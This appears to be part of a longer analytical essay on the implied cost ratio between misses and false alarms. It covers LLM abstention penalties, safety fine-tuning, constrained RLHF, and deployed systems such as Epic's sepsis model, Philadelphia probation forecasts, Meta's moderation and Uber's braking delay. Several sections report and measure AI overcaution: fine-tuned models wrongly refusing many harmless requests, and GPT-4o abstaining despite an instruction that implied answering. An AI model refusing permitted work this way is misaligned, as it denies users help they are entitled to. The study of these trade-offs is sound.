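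The same paper tests a simple way to reduce false answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered accuracy for all four large models in the study. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones. A developer who rejected the method because accuracy fell would be acting on a k below about 0.23 for GPT-5 or 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

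### Estimating k from a model's answers

An auditor can estimate k by finding the questions on which a model is about equally likely to answer or abstain:

1. Tell the model to answer every question. Grade the answers and record a confidence for each, such as the probability the model gives to its chosen option.
2. Ask the same questions again and allow the model to abstain.
3. Find the confidence at which it abstains half the time.
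4. Calculate a, the share of the first answers near that confidence that were right. Then k = a / (1 − a).

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a version of the first three steps on 1,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA. They fitted a logistic curve to the chance of abstaining. In its simplest form, the log-odds of abstaining are b₀ + b₁ × confidence, so the model abstains half the time when its confidence is −b₀ / b₁. For example, if b₀ is 4 and b₁ is −10, that confidence is 0.4.

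The fourth step matters because the confidence may be wrong. If 40% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.4 are right, k is 0.67, but if only 25% are right, k is 0.33. Kumaran and colleagues dealt with this by calibrating the models' probabilities on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

They also included each question's difficulty in the curve, which lets the estimated threshold vary with difficulty. The threshold could vary even if k is constant, because at the same stated confidence a model may be right less often on hard questions. The auditor should compare a on hard and easy questions before reporting a single k.

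In this experiment's prompt, the models were warned that some questions might have no correct option and told that it was better to be safe than sorry. An estimate of k from these answers applies to that prompt and may not hold for an ordinary conversation.

Even without confidences for individual questions, totals across questions can bound the cost ratio. If a model's abstentions are worthwhile, it must score at least as well as it would by always guessing or by always abstaining. The table gives the resulting bounds for results from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues.

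| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when told always to guess | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 0.10 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% | about 0.4 to 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% | up to 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% | up to 0.27 |

When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining was therefore better only if k was at least 5.8/55.9, or 0.10. Answering at all was worthwhile only if k was at most 16.0/20.8, or 0.77. The last two models gave almost the same number of right answers whether or not they had to guess, so their results set no useful lower bound on k.

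The two small models abstained at very different rates, but both could be acting on a k of 0.2, which makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of one in six. About 20% of o4-mini's answers were right. If its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it should have answered every question at that k, and it answered nearly all of them. A low abstention rate can therefore result from uninformative confidence instead of a k near zero.

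### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

If a model follows a scoring rule in its prompt, its estimated k should rise with the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below the 0 they would have got by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three right answers per wrong one. The models therefore either acted as if k were below 3 or applied the correct threshold to overconfident probabilities.

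Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that stating a penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on whether models abstained. They gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the questions wrong. The lower penalties are a weak test, because a model that is right 90% of the time and can't identify its own errors should answer everything at a penalty of 5. At a penalty of 25, the same model should answer nothing, because answering is worthwhile only above 96% confidence.

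*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. A higher threshold should raise abstention, but increasing it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

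Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the number in the prompt did. At the 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as a point penalty, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt allowed abstention but gave no threshold. An auditor who estimated k from any one of these prompts could get a different value with another phrasing.

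For some questions, no k fits the decisions because the model abstains at one threshold but answers at a higher one. A model that follows the rule would do this only if its confidence changed. Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one checkpoint. The stated threshold might itself have changed the models' confidence, and random variation could explain some reversals.

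Poor self-knowledge isn't the only cause. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models did better on this test, but their abstention on ordinary questions still rose by only about 3 points.

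Even models that respond to an instructed confidence threshold can act on a value far from it. Moon reports that in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained from 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so the best guess always had at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the instruction would never have abstained.

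A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each checkpoint's estimate of whether its own answer was right, recalibrated it on labelled questions and passed on only the answers whose estimate was above the threshold. This let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA questions and tested on PopQA questions, the results at 75% were worse than always abstaining. How well an outside threshold controls k therefore depends on how well the calibration holds for the questions users ask.

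### Training with a penalty

Penalties have much more effect when they are part of training. Mohamadi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, deducted k for a wrong one, and trained a separate model for each k. On hard mathematics problems, the published results are consistent with the penalties:

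| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | This model scores highest when k is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | below 0.2 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6% | 0.2 to 7.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34% | 7.1 to 23 |

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. The model trained with a penalty of 10 gave 24.7 fewer right answers per 100 problems than the one trained with a penalty of 1, and 3.5 fewer wrong answers. Choosing the model with the higher penalty is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer is at least 24.7/3.5, or about 7.1, times as bad as a right answer is good. Each training penalty lies within its model's range, but the ranges are too wide to show that the models learned those exact values.

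In logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 always abstained and so scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle if scored with a penalty of 20. Always abstaining was therefore far from optimal even at the higher penalty, so the training penalty doesn't describe the behaviour of the model that always abstained.

Training one model to follow whatever penalty is in the prompt is harder. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems with a randomly varied penalty in the prompt. Abstention rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method intended to solve this problem and reports that an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding,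 failed to produce different behaviour at different targets.

Moon trained OLMo 3, one of the four families, on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A lower threshold should produce more answers. At a threshold of 75%, asking the model to keep replies to a few words raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%. An auditor would have to estimate k again with the prompts that users send.

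### How fine-tuning examples move refusals

When a model decides whether to comply or refuse, a miss is a harmful answer and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless request. Engineers can teach this decision by fine-tuning the model on examples that refuse harmful requests and answer borderline ones, which look harmful but aren't. More refusals among the training examples tend to make the model refuse more, much as more positive examples raise a classifier's scores.

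*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how strong the effect can be without borderline examples. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, only on adversarially worded harmful requests. On a test of such requests, the larger model's rate of harmful answers fell from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%, depending on how they chose the training examples. But its refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 32–36% on plain harmless requests, and from about 20% to 74–84% on harmless requests worded like the adversarial ones.

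Adding borderline examples can reverse much of this. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse certain political requests and added closely matched harmless ones to the training data. In two models, this cut wrongful refusals near the boundary by 48 and 53 percentage points, while intended refusals fell by 3 and 4 points. A simple shift towards compliance would probably have reduced intended refusals by more. The paired examples seem to have helped the models tell the two kinds of request apart, so both the exchange rate and the quality of the decisions changed.

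The number of examples of each kind often comes from convention or tuning. *FalseReject* (2025) followed earlier work in using about nine general examples for each safety example. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 mixtures, with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and chose 1,200 of each because that balanced the two error rates. If "balanced" means that a percentage point of either error rate counts the same, R is the number of harmless requests per harmful one in real traffic, as with balanced accuracy. With one harmful request in 10,000, R would be 9,999, even though the numbers of examples are equal.

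Changing the training mixture doesn't reliably control the trade-off between harmful answers and wrongful refusals either. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while fine-tuning models on school mathematics. Models that gave fewer harmful answers generally made more wrongful refusals. But with one source of safety data, a larger share made the models less safe. With another, a few examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again.

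The wording of the training replies can also affect the exchange rate. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that training on rationales alone led to fewer wrongful refusals than training on refusal statements, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. Two laboratories could therefore use the same number of harmful requests and still get different exchange rates, so an auditor can't calculate R from the mixture alone.

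### Refusals accepted per harmful answer avoided

One can instead calculate the exchange rate from error rates before and after a change. Suppose retraining a model cuts harmful compliance from 2% to 1% of harmful requests and raises wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 0.9% of harmless ones, and that 100 in every million requests are harmful. Per million requests, the change avoids one harmful answer and adds 0.004 × 999,900, or about 4,000, wrongful refusals. The slope formula gives the same figure when the 9,999 harmless requests per harmful one are multiplied by the 0.4-point rise in wrongful refusals and divided by the 1-point fall in harmful compliance.

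If the laboratory could have kept the old version but changed it because of this trade, it acted as if R were at least 4,000.

The same calculation for the models in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* requires assuming a base rate, the share of harmful requests in real traffic, because the paper's test results don't include it. The table uses the refusal rates for plain harmless requests.

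| Change | 1 in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical retraining | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 290–370 | 2,900–3,700 | 29,000–37,000 |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 200–260 | 2,000–2,600 | 20,000–26,000 |

These were experimental models, so the figures show how many wrongful refusals this training would cause, not how many anyone chose to accept. The figures also depend on the test, and the larger model's figure at 1 in 1,000 rises to between 5,500 and 7,600 when the test uses the harmless requests that resemble adversarial ones.

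A reader can do the same calculation from a system card, the report a laboratory publishes about a new model, if it gives both error rates before and after a change and the harmful share of traffic. Without that share, the reader can calculate only the rise in wrongful refusals divided by the fall in harmful compliance, which is 0.4 in the hypothetical case. If a new model makes fewer errors of both kinds than the old one, the comparison gives no exchange rate, because reducing one error didn't require accepting more of the other.

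Laboratories can also run a separate safety classifier on top of the model, but error rates measured by testing that classifier alone can mislead. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, it catches 90 of them and blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, or about 11 for each harmful request it catches.

But if the model already refuses 98 of the 100, only two harmful answers remain. If the classifier catches 90% of those too, it stops 1.8 on average and blocks about 995 requests that the model would have answered properly, or about 550 per harmful answer avoided. To justify adding the classifier, the laboratory therefore needs an R about fifty times higher than the separate test suggests. The two systems may also tend to miss the same requests, which would raise the required R further.

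### Test sets and real traffic

Test sets rarely match real traffic, and some differ from it by design. *FalseReject* measures wrongful refusals partly on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of requests chosen because language models often reject them, so refusal rates on it are bound to be higher than on ordinary requests. If such requests make up one in 200 of the harmless requests that users send, refusing 40% of them adds only 0.2 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests in real traffic.

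Test sets of harmful requests have the same problem. A set of difficult adversarial requests can overstate the number of harmful answers in ordinary use, and an old set can understate it if users have since changed what they ask.

The definition of a harmful answer can also change the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a program that judges whether an answer is harmful with one that judges whether the model complied. Compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful answers, because models often gave safe answers without refusing. In a 1-billion-parameter model, harmful answers became less common during fine-tuning while compliance increased. An exchange rate calculated from compliance would have the wrong sign there, because it would count an improvement in safety as a loss.

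### Why a penalty coefficient isn't the cost ratio

Some developers put the two goals into separate scores. One model, trained on people's preferences, predicts how helpful a response is, and another predicts how harmful it is. Training then maximizes

average reward − λ × average harm score.

λ only converts units of one score into units of the other, so it can't be read as R. If engineers multiply every harm score by 10 and divide λ by 10, training does not change.

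Finding R requires knowing how each decision changes the reward and harm scores. Suppose complying with a harmless request earns 2 more units of reward than refusing, while complying with a harmful one earns 1 more unit than refusing but raises the harm score by 5. With λ at 3, a wrongful refusal loses 2 units and a harmful answer loses 3 × 5 − 1 = 14, so R is 14 / 2 = 7.

The harm model may also give harmless answers a small positive score. If borderline answers score 0.2 higher than refusals, then with λ at 3 the cost of a wrongful refusal is 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4, and R is 10. Doubling λ to 6 raises R to 36. At a λ of 10, the cost of a wrongful refusal is zero, and any higher λ makes the model refuse all borderline requests.

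This calculation gives the cost ratio implied by the training scores. The finished model may act on a different ratio, because training may stop early and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Different scores can also lead to the same decisions, so these scores are only one way to describe the model's behaviour.

### The multiplier in constrained training

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training find λ. Write J_R for the average reward, J_C for the average harm score and d for the limit. Training looks for the highest J_R with J_C at most d, and λ becomes a *Lagrange multiplier* in the formula

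J_R − λ × (J_C − d).

Suppose the best model is at the limit on harm. A small change to its parameters that raises harm by ΔJ_C then raises reward by λ × ΔJ_C, with the same λ for every possible change. If one change gained more reward per unit of harm than another, engineers could make the first and reverse just enough of the second to keep harm the same. Reward would rise, so the model couldn't have been the best one.

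Raising the limit by a small amount Δd therefore raises the highest possible reward by λ × Δd, so λ is the reward gained per extra unit of harm allowed. If the best model is already below the limit, raising the limit doesn't increase the reward, and λ is 0.

Suppose the highest reward a model can reach under a limit of d is 10√d. Lowering the limit from 0.04 to 0.01 then reduces the reward from 2 to 1 and raises λ from 25 to 50. The multiplier λ also depends on the model's ability. A model that could stay within the limit without losing any reward would have a λ of 0, even if its developers cared about harm as much as before. Similarly, when a classifier's false positive rate is fixed, its R changes as the model improves.

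*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought this approach to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method trains separate models of helpfulness and harm, then alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends it to images, gives the second update as

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × J_C,

with J_C here measured from the limit and α controlling the size of the step. If α is 0.1, λ is 2 and harm is 0.5 above the limit, λ rises to 2.21. If harm is 0.5 below the limit, λ falls to 1.81. Both versions divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so reward gets a weight of 1 / (1 + λ). This looks like the cut-off formula 1 / (1 + R), but λ still isn't R.

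The final λ may also differ from the true rate at which reward changes with the harm limit, because λ rises and falls with recent harm scores. An auditor can check it by comparing models trained to two nearby limits and dividing the difference in reward by the difference in harm.

A limit on average harm also doesn't determine how many harmful answers the model may give. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the harm score can be negative for safe responses. One response with a score of 9 and nine with a score of −1 average 0, so they meet a limit of 0, as do ten responses with a score of 0.

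Several successors change the limit or how training applies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original gives no formal guarantee that a trained model meets its limit, and requires the limit to hold with high confidence. To meet this requirement, a developer will generally have to aim below the stated limit, where each further tightening sacrifices more reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the developer must again choose a coefficient that depends on the units of the scores.

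*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response. An operator could change the trade-off after training, much as they could move a classifier's cut-off. To convert a setting into R, an auditor would still have to count harmful answers and wrongful refusals at nearby settings.

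## Ratios recovered from deployed systems, and what was documented

Developers of language models seldom publish the counts of harmful answers and wrongful refusals that would let an outsider calculate R. Researchers and investigators have published more about systems in hospitals, probation offices, social media and cars. Four cases show how much we can learn about R from such figures.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

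Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, supplies hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a cut-off. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

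The model therefore caught 843 cases, raised 6,128 false alarms and correctly left 29,775 stays unflagged. That is 7.3 false alarms per case caught and 17.4 correctly unflagged stays per case missed, so a hospital that uses this cut-off acts as if R were between 7.3 and 17.4. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the slope of the ROC curve at this cut-off implies an R of about 10. The same assumption predicts an area under the curve of 0.64, close to the 0.63 that the study measured, so the assumption is probably approximately correct.

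The range is narrow because the model is weak. For any R outside it, flagging either nobody or everybody would cost less.

The study originally reported that staff would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one case. A correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), changed that figure to 8. An outsider using the original figure would have put the lower bound at 14.

The definition of a catch matters even more. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics. If alerts about patients whom doctors are already treating count as false alarms, the model raised 6,788 useless alerts and 183 useful ones, and the alerts are worth having only if R is at least 37.

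The cut-off of 6 is within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. The company replied that a higher cut-off would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic also said that each organization chooses its own threshold, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. So Epic gave a reason for raising the cut-off, presumably that interruptions are more disruptive for people with many other duties, but it did not give a cost ratio. Each hospital would have to explain its own choice of threshold.

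Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the new model combines many decision trees, addresses earlier criticisms of the method, and lets hospitals fine-tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

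The new version did better than the original at all four health systems in the 2026 study. To compare sites, the researchers found the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one:

| Health system | Cut-off | False positive rate | Bounds on R | R if scores are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 6.7 to 49 | 15 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 2.8 to 32 | 8 |
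| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 3 to 65 | 8 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 4 to 130 | 12 |

The ratios are approximate because the published rates are rounded. They show what a hospital would be accepting if it adopted the 60% target, but they don't describe anyone's values, since that target was the researchers' convention. The scores can't be compared between sites. A cut-off of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory, so an auditor who knew only that Emory's was higher might wrongly conclude that Emory cared less about misses.

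Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation of the new version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied it to 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital network, where the model was running without showing staff its scores. Counting each stay once, they found about six false alerts per true alert. Combined with the published sensitivity and specificity, this puts R between 5.9 and 68. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts per true alert.

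Both counts are legitimate, but they measure different errors. In the count by stay, a false alarm is a patient wrongly flagged at any time. In the hourly count, the same patient can produce several false alarms, and a miss may last only until the next prediction. Anyone who publishes an R needs to state which unit it uses.

### Forecasts of serious crime in Philadelphia

Officials in Philadelphia stated a cost ratio before anyone built the model. The city's Adult Probation and Parole Department wanted to know which of the people it supervised were likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. It planned to use the forecasts to decide who should get more intensive supervision and services, not who should go to prison.

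Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, asked department officials how the two errors compared. The officials generally agreed that a miss was about 10 times as costly as a false alarm, reasoning that a false alarm mainly led to extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US government agency, also records that the department considered a missed forecast followed by a death the costlier error.

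The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They built the ratio in by adjusting, through trial and error, how many people from each class they sampled for each tree. The final model produced 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses when each training case was classified only by trees built without it. They judged the resulting 9.5 false alarms per miss very close to the officials' 10.

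Counting errors doesn't show the rate at which a model trades them at the margin, and here the difference is large. On the half of the data that the researchers had held back, the results were:

| | Not later charged | Later charged |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 30,652 | 198 |
| Flagged | 2,193 | 147 |

There were 14.9 false alarms per catch and 155 correct passes per miss, so the implied R is between 14.9 and 155. If the scores were normally distributed, R would be about 31. The stated ratio of 10 is below this range.

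An R of 10 means flagging people whose chance of being charged is at least 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Of the people the model flagged, only 6.3% were later charged, which is below that threshold. By the officials' ratio, the department would have done better without the model, because the total cost of the forecasts, measured in false alarms, was 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173, while the cost of flagging nobody would have been 3,450.

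Missing outcomes could weaken this conclusion. Berk and colleagues note that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest. Suppose that for every person charged, another with a similar score committed the same crime but was not charged. The model would then have made 294 catches and 2,046 false alarms, which lowers the bound to 7.0 and makes an R of 10 possible again. The officials may also have set their ratio too low, since they doubted that giving extra services to the wrong person was much of a loss.

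The department later adopted broader forecasts for all new cases. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes three successive models that sorted people into high, moderate and low risk. People were now "high risk" if the model forecast that within two years they would commit at least one serious offence, which included robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes as well as murder.

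Department leaders again began with a ratio of 10. An early model built with that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than the roughly 15% of the caseload that staff could supervise at that level. After several attempts, the partners settled on a model that made 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses. Barnes and Hyatt divide the false alarms by the misses and call the result, 2.6, the final cost ratio.

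The model also made 7,112 catches and 96,655 correct passes, so its R is between 1.6 and 21.6. If its scores were normally distributed, R would be about 4.5. Both 10 and 2.6 are within the bounds, so the figures aren't enough to tell whether leaders had changed their minds about harm. The written history suggests that they had mainly run out of staff, in which case 2.6 doesn't describe their values or the trade-off at the margin.

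These counts may also overstate how well the model performs. It identified 61% of the people who committed serious offences in the data used to build it, but only 35% in a separate group from 2001. Barnes and Hyatt suggest that small differences between the samples may explain the accompanying drop in overall accuracy. It may also be because many people had several cases, so a tree could be trained on one of a person's cases and tested on another.

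Philadelphia's records are still unusually good because they show who chose the ratio, when and why, and what forced a change. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, describes the approach as one in which agency officials, not statisticians, make the crucial policy decisions. But officials control the result only if someone translates their ratio into the right cut-off rather than into a ratio of error counts.

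### Meta's filters

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*. He called this a trade-off in which Meta would catch less harmful material but take down fewer innocent people's posts.

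This amounts to a decision to lower R, at least for posts that the filters still judge. For example, if a filter with calibrated scores moved its cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95, R would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. These cut-offs are invented, because Meta's announcement gave the direction of the change but not its size.

At the same time, the company limited proactive filtering to illegal and high-severity violations, and would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company would also more often require several reviewers to agree before removing a post. Extra reviewers can make decisions more accurate, which reduces both kinds of error, so a lower R may not account for every avoided mistake.

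Meta's estimate of its mistakes gives a weak lower bound for the old policy. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company says it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. That is 0.11 to 0.25 false alarms per correct removal, so R averaged over all these decisions was at least that high. There is no matching upper bound, because Meta reports what it misses as *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to violating content, which can't be converted into a number of missed posts.

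The same report says that mistakes had fallen by half, while prevalence remained low and largely unchanged for most problem areas. These figures suggest that Meta avoided many false alarms with few extra misses, which would mean the old cut-offs had implied a high R at the margin. But prevalence may understate the filters' extra misses, because user reports may have replaced some of the filters' catches and a violating post that few people see hardly affects prevalence. The figures are therefore better evidence for Zuckerberg's claim about fewer mistaken removals than for how much harmful material the change let through.

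So Meta's leadership set the direction and recorded a reason, but outsiders can't calculate R either before or after the change.

### A one-second delay before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

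When the car planned an extreme manoeuvre, a feature called "action suppression" held back any braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to avoid unnecessary hard braking in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that second.

The rule trades harm from late braking against needless hard stops. To get a number from it, let q be the share of planned hard stops that respond to real hazards, and f the share of false alarms that clear up within a second. Let H be the extra harm that a one-second delay causes at a real hazard, and B the cost of a needless hard stop. Waiting is worthwhile on average if q × H is at most (1 − q) × f × B, which means that

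H / B ≤ f × (1 − q) / q.

The rule doesn't specify any of the quantities on the right. If a one-second delay clears up 90% of false alarms and one planned stop in 1,000 is for a real hazard, the engineers acted as if H were at most 899 times B. If only one in 100,000 is for a real hazard, the limit is about 90,000, though the code would be the same. An investigator could estimate q and f from logs of the car's planned stops, but this would give only an upper limit. A lower limit would require another option that the engineers rejected, such as a two-second delay.

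The engineers' estimate of H also depended on the person in the driver's seat. According to KQED's description of the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and relied on an attentive operator to intervene. If engineers expected the operator to prevent 99 of every 100 collisions, one second of delay would have seemed a hundredth as harmful as with an empty seat. They could then have accepted the delay even if they considered a death extremely bad.

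That expectation failed in Tempe, where the operator began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it. KQED's summary of the preliminary report says the system was not designed to alert the driver, whereas IEEE Spectrum, writing about the completed investigation, says it alerted her as the suppression began. Even a prompt alert would have left her very little time.

Uber's engineers set the rule for a documented purpose, but that doesn't show that anyone compared H with B. An engineer might have chosen one second because it made test rides tolerable.

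### What documentation rules require

Model cards are short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its uses and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, where they ask developers to state which decision thresholds they use and why. The paper's example card, for a detector of smiling faces, gives results at a threshold of 0.5 and notes that the error rates there all fall within a similar range. This gives some reason for the threshold but doesn't indicate whether one error is worse than the other.

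Developers often leave the relevant parts of model cards blank. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. The study looked at whole sections, so it didn't measure how often developers justify their cut-offs, but they can hardly do so in a card that has no evaluation.

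Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems are legally required to prepare. This includes the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A cut-off that the provider chooses is arguably a key design choice, so the provider should have to explain it.

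Annex IV also requires providers to document "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as accuracy, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider could describe how it balanced accuracy against robustness without mentioning how it traded misses against false alarms. The annex does not specifically require the base rate or the error rates at neighbouring cut-offs.

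Even a complete file might not help the public, because the provider keeps it for the authorities, and the instructions that accompany the system need only include its accuracy and the metrics used. The annex also applies to the provider, but the organization that uses the system may set the cut-off, as hospitals do with Epic's model.

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Social media filters are not on the list of high-risk uses. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated moderation. Error rates at one setting would give bounds on R if the platform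 also published the share of posts that break its rules.

### Whether developers can leave the value judgement to others

Some developers might object that choosing a cost ratio isn't their job. Philosophers of science debated a version of this objection in the 1950s.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because accepting hypotheses is part of science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

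For a classifier, accepting the hypothesis that a case is positive means flagging it, and the evidence is "strong enough" when the case's probability of being positive reaches 1 / (1 + R). A developer who ships a system with a fixed cut-off has made the judgement Rudner described, whether or not anyone discussed it.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them, and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. He also argued that no single level of confidence would be right for everyone, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes and mistakes harm them to different degrees. For instance, a rapid response team and a busy ward nurse may want to act on different probabilities of sepsis. Epic's statement that each hospital chooses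 its own threshold follows the same reasoning.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have judged the evidence for it sufficient. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey seems right, since a forecaster can say there is a 30% chance of rain without first deciding whether to accept that the chance is exactly 30%.

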